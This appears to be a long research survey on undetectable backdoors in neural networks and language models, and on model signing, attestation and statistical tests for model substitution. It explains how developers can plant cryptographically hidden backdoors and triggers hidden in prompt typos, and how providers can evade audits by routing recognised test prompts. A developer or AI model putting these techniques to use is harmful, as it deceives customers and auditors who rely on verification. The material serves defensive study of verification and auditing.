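Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a white-box result for networks with many layers. The network has to satisfy three constraints:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers into a smaller number, *m*. The developer draws its entries from a normal distribution, and training never changes them.
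- The remaining layers roughly preserve distances. Two points that are close together when they enter these layers cannot end up far apart, and points that are far apart cannot end up very close. The distortion bound limits how much the stretching may vary.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

This backdoor changes the input substantially while leaving the output almost the same, whereas the bank's changes the answer with a tiny edit. Two different inputs with nearly identical outputs are said to collide. If a security system compares images by their outputs, a collision could make it treat one picture as a match for another.

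For example, a first layer might have one output and four inputs with weights 1.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.4. Raising the first and third inputs by 1 and lowering the second and fourth by 1 changes the output by 1.1 − 0.4 + 0.7 − 1.4, which is zero. This pattern of pluses and minuses is the backdoor key. It works for every input because adding it changes the first layer's output by the same amount whatever the input is. The later layers receive nearly the same numbers as before and cannot magnify the difference much.

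Anyone can find such a pattern for four weights by trial and error. With thousands of inputs and many outputs, a single pattern has to balance all the rows of weights at once. Even an honest developer's matrix almost certainly has a pattern that does so very closely, because there are 2^*n* possible patterns, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it. The dishonest developer avoids the search by choosing the pattern first and then drawing each row at random from the rows that this pattern nearly balances.

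This procedure is slightly more likely to draw a matrix that many patterns balance than one that few patterns balance. Most of the proof shows that the number of balancing patterns hardly varies between matrices when *m* is much smaller than *n*, so the bias is small. A tester with unlimited time could find a balancing pattern, but this would be little evidence of a backdoor because honestly generated matrices have them too.

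### Strength and distance in a worked case

Bogdanov and colleagues also measure how much power the key gives its holder. Their definition of backdoor strength compares two output distances:

strength = (smallest distance between the outputs of two different inputs that an efficient attacker without the key can find) ÷ (largest distance between the outputs of an input and its altered version when the developer uses the key)

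A strength above 1 means that the developer can produce closer collisions than anybody else. The main theorem is that every efficient training procedure meeting the three constraints has a backdoored counterpart. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total variation distance between the models the two procedures produce is about √(*m*/*n*), and the strength is at least 2^(*n*/*m*) divided by √(*nm*) times the distortion bound. Only the bound on the strength depends on an unproven assumption, which is that lattice problems are hard.

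For a network with *n* = 10,000 inputs and a first layer that compresses them to *m* = 100 numbers, *n*/*m* is 100 and √(*nm*) is 1,000, so the strength is about 2^100 / (1,000 × the distortion bound). Since 2^100 is about 10^30, even a distortion bound of one million would leave a strength of around 10^21. The distance between honest and backdoored models is about √(100/10,000), or 0.1.

At a distance of 0.1, even the best possible test is only slightly better than guessing. If half of all models had the backdoor, it would classify 55% of models correctly, compared with 50% for coin tosses. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest models could catch at most 15% of backdoored ones. Running more tests on the same model would not help, because the limit already applies to every combination of tests.

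The paper describes a simple test that comes within constant and logarithmic factors of the theoretical limit. The tester squares all the weights in the first layer and adds them up. In the worked case, the sum averages 1,000,000 for an honest matrix and about 999,900 for a backdoored one, because each of the 100 rows has lost its variation in one direction. But the sum varies from model to model with a standard deviation of about 1,400, which is much larger than the difference of 100. A tester who set the threshold halfway between the two averages would be right about 51% of the time.

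An advantage of 0.1 is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and it could add up across models. If a developer released 1,000 models, each with a newly drawn backdoored first layer, the combined shortfall would be slightly more than twice its standard deviation. An auditor would then have reason to suspect the developer, though still not any particular model. The developer could respond by choosing a larger ratio of *n* to *m*, which makes the distance smaller and the backdoor stronger.

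The backdoored procedure differs from the honest one only in how it draws the random numbers for the first layer. The training data, the code that updates the weights and every later step are the same. The dataset contains no poisoned examples for an auditor to find. The data would match a hash published before training, and a replay that started from the recorded first layer would reproduce the final weights. To rule out the backdoor, the verifier would also have to supply the random numbers or confirm how the developer had drawn them.

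The paper's experiments are small. One used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of clothing with 784 pixels each, and a fixed first layer that compressed each image to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was about 89% accurate. In that output, an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original than a picture of another ankle boot was. However, *n*/*m* is only about 3 here. With constants ignored, the formulas give a distance of about 0.57 and a guaranteed strength below 1, so the theorem provides no real assurance for this network.

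In another experiment, the researchers hid patterns in first layers with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. These patterns balanced the rows hundreds of millions of times more closely than the best patterns that three search methods could find. To get this gap, the researchers made the balance closer than the theorem allows, so a tester with unlimited computing power could tell these matrices from honestly generated ones. They think it plausible that no efficient test could do so, but have not proved it.

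### A flaw in the 2022 construction

An undetectable backdoor can still be of little use to its owner. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that the 2022 paper did not analyse whether somebody without the key could alter inputs just as effectively. The cosine construction has a strength below 1, meaning that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the developer who holds it. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with this observation.

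Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had argued that their backdoors need far smaller changes to an input than naturally occurring weaknesses do. The criticism does not affect their proof that testers cannot detect the backdoor, or their signature construction. But it means the cosine version does not demonstrate a lasting power that only the developer has, which was the danger that motivated it. The 2026 construction does demonstrate such a power, but it concerns collisions, which are less obviously useful to a criminal than approved loans.

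### The same secret as proof of authorship

A developer can also show that it made a model by using a secret that only it could have planted. The developer reveals its pattern of pluses and minuses, and the verifier queries the model once with the pattern and once with all zeros. If the two outputs are almost identical, the verifier accepts the claim. The verifier needs only these two queries, not access to the weights. Under the same lattice assumption, nobody else can compute a pattern that passes, even with the full model.

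The developer can reveal the pattern to support its claim only once, because anyone who sees it can then make the same claim. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, so that the developer could show repeatedly that it knows a valid pattern without disclosing it. They expect such proofs to be practical because the check is so simple.

This supports only a narrow provenance claim. The pattern belongs to the first layer, so it identifies whoever generated that layer. If another company kept the layer and retrained everything after it, the original developer's pattern would still pass. The pattern also provides no information about the training data. The proof of authorship is also a working backdoor. A developer that offers one shows its customers that it can produce collisions in the model at will, and they have only its word that it won't.

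### Obfuscated models

The constructions described so far hide a backdoor from white-box testers only in networks with a special first layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that works for any neural network and any training method, but assumes that developers routinely obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A developer might do this for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data.

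The method converts a trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. It uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which guarantees that if two circuits have the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. This guarantee doesn't directly cover a backdoored circuit and an honest one, because their outputs sometimes differ. The 2022 paper mentioned this kind of obfuscation but judged its guarantee too weak to hide a backdoor.

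Kalavasis and colleagues get around the problem with a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short secret string into a longer one that looks random. The backdoored circuit stores a long string and activates the backdoor only for an input containing a short string that the generator expands into the stored one. If the short strings have 128 bits and the long ones have 256, the generator can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible long strings, so a truly random stored string would almost certainly have no matching short string. The backdoor could then never activate, and the circuit would behave exactly like one without a backdoor, so obfuscation would hide the difference. Nobody can efficiently tell a truly random string from one the generator produced, so nobody can efficiently tell a working backdoor from one that can never activate. The circuit also requires a valid signature, so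 that a person who sees one input that triggers the backdoor cannot make others.

For language models, the attacker needs another way to place the secret in the input, because text has no insignificant digits. The paper assumes that the attacker can hide a string of bits in a prompt without visibly changing its meaning. It suggests, for example, that a normal spelling could stand for 0 and a common typing error for 1. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, which takes over when the hidden string passes the check. The paper does not build the hiding method, and it leaves open how to prevent other people from reusing a language-model trigger they have seen.

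This result is broad, but it shows only that a tester cannot distinguish a backdoored obfuscated model from an honest model that is also obfuscated. The theorem does not cover a customer who insists on an ordinary, unobfuscated network, and a developer's refusal to supply one would be informative. Bogdanov and colleagues also acknowledge that their constructions are purely theoretical. They describe indistinguishability obfuscation as far from practical and consider the honest models in this scheme contrived because each must contain an obfuscated circuit.

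### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Detecting a backdoor may not be necessary to remove the threat. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that neutralise any backdoor without first checking for one, and compares them to washing your hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Two of its four authors also co-wrote the 2022 paper.

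The starting point is an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To compute 37 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 81, and uses the program to compute 37 + 81, which gives 18, and 45 − 81, which gives 64 (−36 plus 100). The user then enters 18 + 64 and gets 82, which is correct. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the whole calculation fails at most 45% of the time. Repeating it with new random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. A wrong answer planted at 37 + 45 has almost no effect, because the user rarely enters that sum.

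The same treatment works for a machine learning model if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. If they are close to a linear function (a weighted sum of the numbers in the input), the defender can work out the answer for one input from the model's answers for several others. The defender chooses these other inputs at random so that each looks like an ordinary case. Since the model is accurate on most ordinary cases, a backdoor that affects only particular inputs cannot corrupt many of the answers. The defender only needs to query the model and makes no assumption about how its developer trained it.

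The paper proves results of this kind when the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. In these cases, the defender cleans the model's answer to one input at a time. For certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs, the defender can produce an entire clean model. The cleaned answers are guaranteed to be accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor, but individual answers may still be wrong.

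Earlier defences relied on smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. The 2022 paper proved that this neutralises backdoors triggered by only small changes to an input, but a developer who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues identify another weakness, using the example of an outside developer who gives a tax authority a fraud detector with a secret list of favoured taxpayers. The developer can corrupt the model's answers for every input resembling a favoured taxpayer's return, so all the noisy versions get the same false answer. The researchers' method avoids this by querying inputs that need not resemble the return being checked.

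The defence depends on an assumption about the problem the model is meant to solve. The paper shows that some such assumption is unavoidable, since no secure method can work for every distribution of data. The defence must also take fewer resources than training a new model, because otherwise the customer could train one instead. These requirements limit its practical appeal, because customers mostly go to outside developers with problems much harder than fitting a weighted sum, and for those problems nobody has shown how to recover one answer from answers to randomly chosen questions. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

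### How far this reaches large language models

None of these theorems proves that a developer could plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in one of today's large language models. Those models learn their first layer during training instead of keeping a random one fixed, and nothing guarantees that their later layers preserve distances. The distance condition is hard to meet even for ordinary image classifiers. A network that sorts pictures into ten categories has to compress its results into ten numbers at the end, which violates the conditions of the 2026 theorem. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore built a network that produces long descriptions of images instead of categories.

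The hidden behaviours, colliding inputs and reversed loan decisions, are also very different from making a coding assistant insert security flaws for one particular customer. Bogdanov and colleagues list other and stronger forms of control as an open question. Only the obfuscation construction can replace a language model's entire behaviour, and it depends on tools that nobody can run at that scale. However, research is moving towards more practical networks. Bogdanov and colleagues cite two other papers from 2026 that plant backdoors in modern image classifiers, with guarantees that are computational or based on experiments.

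The theorems rule out a universal test for certifying that a network is clean. They do not show that detection is hopeless for backdoors made by ordinary means, such as poisoned examples, and existing audits sometimes find these. A scan that finds nothing is evidence only that the model has no backdoor of the kinds the scanner can find.

The black-box result applies most directly to current practice. A provider that serves a language model over the internet could use ordinary software in front of the model to check each prompt for a valid signature, perhaps disguised as a tracking code in a web address, and switch to a different model when it found one. The provider would not need to hide anything in the weights. Customers who can only send prompts could not discover this without forging a signature, however many prompts they tried.

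## Signatures, release records and the link between the tested and the released model

Even if a verifier cannot show that a model is clean, model signing lets them check who released it and whether anyone has altered it since. Signing takes little effort, and some large companies already do it, but it does not show whether the signer is honest.

### How a developer signs a model

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that maintains security tools for open-source software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that treats a model as a folder of files. The folder usually holds the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The configuration file and tokenizer also affect how the model behaves, so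 if a developer signed only the weights, an attacker could alter the other files without invalidating the signature.

The signing tool first hashes every file, splitting very large ones into chunks so it can hash several at once. Meiklejohn and colleagues timed this on a server with 128 virtual processors. Hashing the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, about 30 gigabytes, took one second. The 405-billion-parameter version, about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes, mostly because disk speed was limited. The remaining steps added less than a second for either model.

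The tool then lists the files and their hashes in a manifest and signs the whole manifest. This prevents anyone from combining the tokenizer of one release with the weights of another.

If a developer signs with a key that it keeps for years, a thief who copies the key can sign malicious models in the developer's name. Sigstore, an OpenSSF project for signing software, avoids long-lived keys. Its signing tool creates a new key pair, and the developer logs in to an account with a provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties the public key to that account. Once the tool has signed the manifest, the developer no longer needs the secret key.

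The tool also submits the hash, signature and certificate to a public log, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. The log organises its entries in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each step from that entry to the final hash, which takes about 30 hashes in a log of a billion entries. The developer publishes this proof, the certificate and the signature alongside the model.

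After downloading the model, the user's tool checks the signature, the certificate and the log proof, then hashes the files again and compares each hash with the manifest. The user has to specify whose signature to expect, because an impostor can also produce a valid signature under their own name. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends checking again just before loading the model. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also suggests that sites hosting models reject uploads containing files that the manifest does not list.

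The log helps with detection more than prevention. If someone breaks into a developer's account and signs a model, the developer can find an entry that it did not make. Users can also check that they have the same version as everybody else. The log is less effective against a dishonest developer, which can sign a special version for one customer and log that too. Outsiders would see a second hash, which looks much like a routine update, but they would not see what had changed.

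### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that whoever controlled the key, or the account behind it, signed a list of hashes, and that the files on the user's disk match this list. When Google (2025) launched the first stable version of the signing library, it went slightly further and wrote that users can verify that an application's model "is exactly the model that was created by the developers". Strictly, users can verify only that it is the model the developers signed, and somebody may have changed the model before it was signed.

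CoSAI acknowledges that an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication, so it recommends signing them as early as possible and again on release. If an honest system signs the weights when training ends, swapping them later produces a release manifest that does not match the first. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing models just before publication. That signature alone does not protect against tampering during earlier packaging and optimisation.

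The signer may also be someone other than the developer. NVIDIA's example of a model with a "Signed" badge is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA's signature can show that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but to know that they came unchanged from Meta, a user needs Meta's signature or has to rely on NVIDIA. NVIDIA's instructions also tell users to download the verification certificate from NVIDIA's own servers. An attacker who controlled the servers hosting the model, signature and certificate could replace all three, and a first-time user with no independent copy of the certificate could not detect the change.

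None of the signing steps examines what the weights do. They all succeed on a backdoored model if the developer signs it from its own account, as do the hospital's checks on its letter-sorting model. Ordinary software has had the same problem. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its product, and the company then signed the result with its genuine key.

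CoSAI answers that users should decide whose claims to trust, and trust a signer less if a claim turns out to be false. This is reasonable for claims people can check later, such as a test score on an open model, but it is a weak deterrent against backdoors, which audits often miss. However, a signature prevents the developer from disowning the files. If researchers later find a backdoor in signed weights, the developer cannot easily claim that a hosting site swapped them, though the developer can still blame an insider or poisoned web data.

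A model's signature also stops matching when someone quantizes the model, which means storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Quantizing changes nearly every byte, and many people run quantized copies made by someone other than the developer. The title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) describes this problem. CoSAI recommends that whoever quantizes a model sign the result as a new model and record which model it came from.

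### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has experimented with signing models automatically on upload. According to OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025), the site obtained a certificate for the uploader's account and signed on the uploader's behalf. Uploaders had nothing extra to do, which matters because few people sign voluntarily. But anyone who uploaded a model with a stolen login would also get a valid signature, and users would have to trust the site not to sign in anyone's name without permission.

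Signature checking lags behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a July study of how companies load models onto their servers, reports that verification during download remains a manual step. The closest thing to an automatic check it found is a Sigstore component, also distributed by Red Hat, which verifies a model's signature before the program using the model can start. The component does this only for programs that the operator has labelled for checking.

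OpenSSF is still extending the standard. In *Signing the Future*, a July 2026 OpenSSF podcast episode, Mihai Maruseac discusses covering datasets and agent workflows as well as models. Maruseac leads OpenSSF's AI working group and now works at OpenAI. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* announces a new group on the provenance of models throughout their life. The figure of under 2% for Hugging Face's own signing option comes from studies published in 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor estimate of how many models are signed in 2026.

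### Build records, bills of materials and release gates

A signature can cover statements about a model as well as its files. Many models come with a model card, a page where the developer describes the model's intended use, training, test results and risks. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that nothing prevents a publisher from lying in a model card, and that cards are often vague about training data. If the developer signs the card together with the weights, users know who made the statements but have no more evidence that they are true.

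A *build record* describes how a file was produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a well-developed framework for build records in ordinary software. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists what SLSA records contain, including who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and hashes of the components. These records are most useful when a separate build service writes them, because a programmer then cannot easily falsify them. But a developer that trains a model on its own cluster controls the machines that write the record.

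A *bill of materials* lists what went into a product. For a model, this can include its datasets, parent model and software libraries. If a library or dataset is found to be compromised, companies can search their lists for affected models. But a developer can leave a poisoned dataset off the list, just as they can leave it out of a model card.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a release gate that requires this kind of evidence before a model enters a company's trusted systems. The training claims it requires cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and logs of the run. The release claims it requires include the file format, any embedded code, scan results, basic tests and the permissions the model needs. The training claims are signed statements containing the model's hash, so nobody can reuse them for another model. The release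 claims go into a bill of materials.

The gate can admit a model, block it or quarantine it for a person to review. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can execute code when it loads. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and reports what is missing. If the company also has a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious software, it can load the model there. An unexpected attempt to connect to the internet would be grounds for blocking the model.

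Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well the gate works, and they acknowledge that scanning files cannot reliably find subtle backdoors. Their planned tests include backdoored models, but only to see how the gate handles models with insufficient evidence of origin. A harder case is a dishonest developer who submits a backdoored model with every signature and document in order, because nothing in the basic design would cause the gate to block it.

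The gate's limits on what an admitted model may do would still help. If the company blocks a model's outgoing connections, the model cannot send customer data to its maker, even if its maker was dishonest. But blocking connections does not prevent a coding assistant from writing insecure code.

### A proposed chain from data to answer

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes linking signed records from the training data through to each answer the model gives. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. Submission does not imply IETF endorsement. Sharif, of the London company CyberSecAI, was the sole author of the 31 March 2026 version, which expired on 2 October. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites a revised version from August.

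The March draft starts with a signed record of the training data, which contains the top hash of a Merkle tree built from every document. The record for the weights includes a hash of the data record, and an optional record for a quantized version includes a hash of the weights record. The chain continues through deployment to a signature on each answer. An auditor can follow these links backwards and detect any record changed after another record cited it.

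In Sharif's draft, the only link between data and weights is a citation, and the signer of the weights record chooses which data record to cite. A developer can therefore train on poisoned data and cite the record of a clean dataset, although Sharif describes the scheme as an "unbroken chain of cryptographic evidence". The draft lists unproven claims about the quality or licensing of data as a threat, but its own sample data record states without proof that all documents are licensed and that a screening for poison flagged none of them.

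The table below separates values that somebody can recompute from values that the developer supplies. Its fields come from Tan and colleagues, Sharif's draft and ordinary model cards.

| Field | Where the value comes from | How a verifier could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Measured from the files | Hash the files again |
| Hashes of data, code and software environment | Measured from files that the developer selects | Hash the same files, which does not show that the training run used them |
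| Settings, random seeds, start and end times | The developer's own logs | Rerun some of the training, which cannot confirm the times |
| Malware scan | Measured, usually by the developer | Scan the files again |
| Error introduced by quantization | Calculated from both sets of weights | Repeat the calculation |
| Test score | Measured by whoever ran the test | Repeat the test on the same weights |
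| Poison screening | The developer fills it in | Screen the actual training data |
| Licences of the training data | The developer fills them in | Audit the actual training data |
| Intended use and known risks | The developer writes them | Test the model, which gives a partial answer |

More sophisticated commitments to the training data also depend on the developer's honesty. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe one that lets a developer prove whether a given document is in a training set without revealing the others. In their tests, committing to 100 million entries took 96 seconds, while a proof took tens of microseconds. This could help settle a copyright complaint. But the researchers warn that the proofs mean little unless the committed data is what the developer trained on. A developer that trained on a poisoned document but left it out of the commitment could later produce a valid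 proof that the document was not in the training set.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

Even a test score, which others can in principle measure again, may come from a different model from the one people download. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. The score put Maverick in second place, but it came from a different version from the downloadable one. Meta's announcement called the tested model an "experimental chat version", and a note elsewhere described it as optimised for conversation.

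Users soon noticed that the leaderboard version gave longer answers with many more emojis. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena changed its rules and added the released version, which ranked around 32nd. Meta had not completely concealed the difference, but many readers reasonably took the score to describe the model they could download.

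Leaderboards could have prevented most of the confusion by publishing the hash of the tested weights next to each score, so that anyone could compare it with the manifest of the released model. For open models, the testing organisation can download the signed files and compute the hash itself. But leaderboards often test unreleased models through the developer's own servers, and then they have to trust the developer about which weights are running. LMArena could measure the difference between the tested and released versions of Maverick because Meta had published the weights. With a closed model, nobody outside the company could have repeated the test on a version they knew to be the released one.

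### Running the test inside secure hardware

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a way to test a closed model without relying on the developer's word about its identity. The developer sends encrypted weights to a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the auditor sends encrypted test questions and a marking program. Neither side sees the other's material. The TEE hashes the weights, questions and marking program, runs the test in a sandbox so that malicious code from either side cannot interfere, and publishes the overall result in a public log. A signature from the hardware vendor's key ties the score to the hashes.

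Customers can then use the model in another TEE. Before answering any prompts, this second TEE checks that the weights the provider loaded match the hash in the audit record, and it stops if they do not. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the score. This would have exposed a switch like the one at LMArena if customers had checked the statements. Most providers do not offer these statements, and other ways of identifying a model behind an API are much less certain.

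The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without access to a graphics chip. The researchers gave a small version of Llama 3.1 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising text and toxic conversations.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor inside the TEE | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
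| Ordinary processor without the TEE | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics chip without the TEE | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but this figure matches the ordinary processor without the TEE. With the TEE, the cost was about 48 times that of the graphics chip. Testing one million tokens would take more than six days and cost $58, compared with about 83 minutes and $1.20 on the graphics chip. Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times with graphics chips that support secure computing, but they had not built this.

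The lower accuracy has a different cause. The researchers had quantized the model to four bits per weight to fit it into the TEE. Their protocol can perform this step inside a TEE and attest that one model came from the other. They suggest this would let a developer deploy the full model after an audit of the smaller one. However, the attestation proves only that the conversion took place, not that the two models behave alike. Here, their scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, partly because of the lower precision. Sharif also cites research in which attackers planted behaviour that appeared only after quantization, with a success rate of 88.7%. A customer should therefore insist that the audited hash belong to the exact version in use.

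Users must also trust the hardware vendor, which was Amazon in the prototype, and researchers have broken several kinds of TEE. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on hardware from different vendors so that each party can choose which result to believe. But every additional TEE holds a copy of the weights and questions, so breaking any one of them could leak both.

### Proving a score without special hardware

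A zero-knowledge proof can tie a score to a set of weights without requiring trust in a chip's manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses a type of proof that is short and quick to check. The developer runs a fixed set of secret weights on public questions and produces proofs that these weights gave the stated answers. Anyone can check the proofs and calculate the score from the answers without learning the weights. The developer cannot use a different model for the difficult questions.

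The method works in principle for any standard neural network, and South and colleagues demonstrated it on a sample of existing models. The obstacle is the time needed to compute the proofs. Schnabl and colleagues describe the method as orders of magnitude slower than their own, which was about a hundred times slower than a graphics chip. For a large language model with a long test, a TEE is much closer to practical, although it adds the assumption that the hardware is sound.

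The proof also does not establish which model the developer will run later. To show that the score applies to the product, the developer has to release files that match the proven weights, or prove that the same weights produced each answer it serves. Proving each answer would multiply the computation again.

### Correct scores that still mislead

All these methods can certify the score of a model that had already seen the questions. For example, a model might normally answer 60% of a 500-question test correctly. If the developer trains it on 100 of the questions until it has memorised the answers, it should get those 100 right and about 240 of the other 400, raising its score to 68%. A TEE or a zero-knowledge proof would confirm the 68%, and a hash would confirm that the developer released the same model. Some critics accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions, which Meta denied.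 Knowing exactly which weights each organisation had tested could not have settled that dispute.

South and colleagues' method uses public questions, which a developer can add to its training data. Schnabl and colleagues instead encrypt the auditor's questions and release only the overall result, so the developer does not see the questions even during the test. However, outsiders see only a hash of the test, so they have to trust the auditor to write good questions and not to leak them.

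A developer can also inflate a score by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. On a 500-question test, luck typically moves the score of a model with 50% accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points, so a developer that tests 20 equally good versions can expect the best score to be about four points too high. Putting every attested result in a public log would expose the discarded attempts, but only for tests that the developer cannot run privately.

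## Identifying a model from its outputs or weights

Most providers offer neither an attestation nor a proof with their answers, so a customer who wants to know which model answered a query has to infer it from the answers. It can also be hard to tell where a model came from, because a company may claim to have trained it from scratch when it adapted someone else's. Statistical tests help with both problems, and some need no cooperation from the company under suspicion.

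### Substitution by the provider

Large models are expensive to run, so a provider can save money by answering with a smaller model or by quantizing the advertised one more heavily than it admits. It might also add a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as coming from its service, or make a mistake in its software. In each case the customer sees ordinary text under the advertised name.

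In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin bought answers from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints (one company's service for one model), 11 gave answers statistically inconsistent with the weights Meta had released, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon's. Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

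The test does not show why an endpoint differs, so a failure could be due to a cheaper model, an undisclosed optimisation or a bug. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that affect answers. One of them, Together, said it quantised models, yet all its endpoints passed. Liang co-founded Together; the paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication. The figures are two years old, so they are weak evidence of how these companies behave now.

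Unofficial resellers seem less likely to serve the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to closed models, often in countries where the developer does not sell it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with those of known models. One of the eleven, sold as GPT-5, matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

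Zhang and colleagues caution that lower accuracy shows that the service does not reproduce the official one, but an unreliable connection could also cause this. A fingerprint that matches another model is better evidence of substitution, though still probabilistic. A service can also pass the test and switch models later.

### Comparing two samples of answers

Gao and colleagues use a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The auditor generates one set by running the released weights and the other by querying the provider with the same prompts and settings.

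Gao and colleagues measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which both have the same token. Suppose the reference model completes a sentence with "the old bridge" and "the old river", while the provider returns "the new road" and "the new house". Two answers from the same collection match in two positions, but answers from different collections match in only one. The test statistic adds the average similarity within each collection and subtracts twice the average similarity between them, which gives 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. If both collections came from the same model, answers would be about as similar across the collections as within them, and the result would be near zero.

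Chance can also produce a positive result. To account for this, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two collections many times and recalculate the statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), after each shuffle. If the original value exceeds 99% of the shuffled ones, chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one in a hundred audits.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included quantization and watermarking. The test also usually detected fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 examples. Each audit of a real endpoint cost less than a dollar.

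### Quantized models and evasive providers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried several tests on providers that save money in less obvious ways. They first trained classifiers to recognise a model by its style, which earlier research had found to be about 98% accurate for models from different families. Accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, when the classifiers had to distinguish a model from its own 8-bit version.

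Benchmark scores were not much better at distinguishing a model from its 8-bit version. Llama 3 70B answered 88.4% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, and its 8-bit version answered 87.5%. The 8-bit version scored higher on a set of hard science questions. Asking a model to identify itself also fails. Its answer is usually right about its family and developer but not its size or precision, and a provider can add a hidden instruction to give another name.

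The MMD test also did badly. For smaller models, its power to detect 8-bit versions stayed below 20%, which conflicts with Gao and colleagues' finding that the test was strong against that kind of quantization. For larger models, the test initially worked, but a provider could defeat it by taking 20% of the answers from the quantized model and the rest from the real one. The test then raised an alarm no more often than for an honest provider.

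A provider can also evade audits by sending benchmark questions that it recognises to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one. The auditor's best defence is to use unpublished prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

Some providers return the probability the model assigned to each token, which is far more informative than the token alone. An auditor with the released weights can calculate the same probabilities and compare them. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest test that needs only software, but even an honest provider's figures differ slightly from the auditor's because of its hardware and software. A provider can also stop returning the probabilities, or return correct ones only when it suspects an audit.

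### Tests from 2026

More recent tests focus on providers that replace only some answers. Detecting this is difficult partly because honest providers serve the same model in different ways. They use different sampling settings, repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them. An auditor who compares every provider with a single reference configuration will wrongly accuse honest companies.

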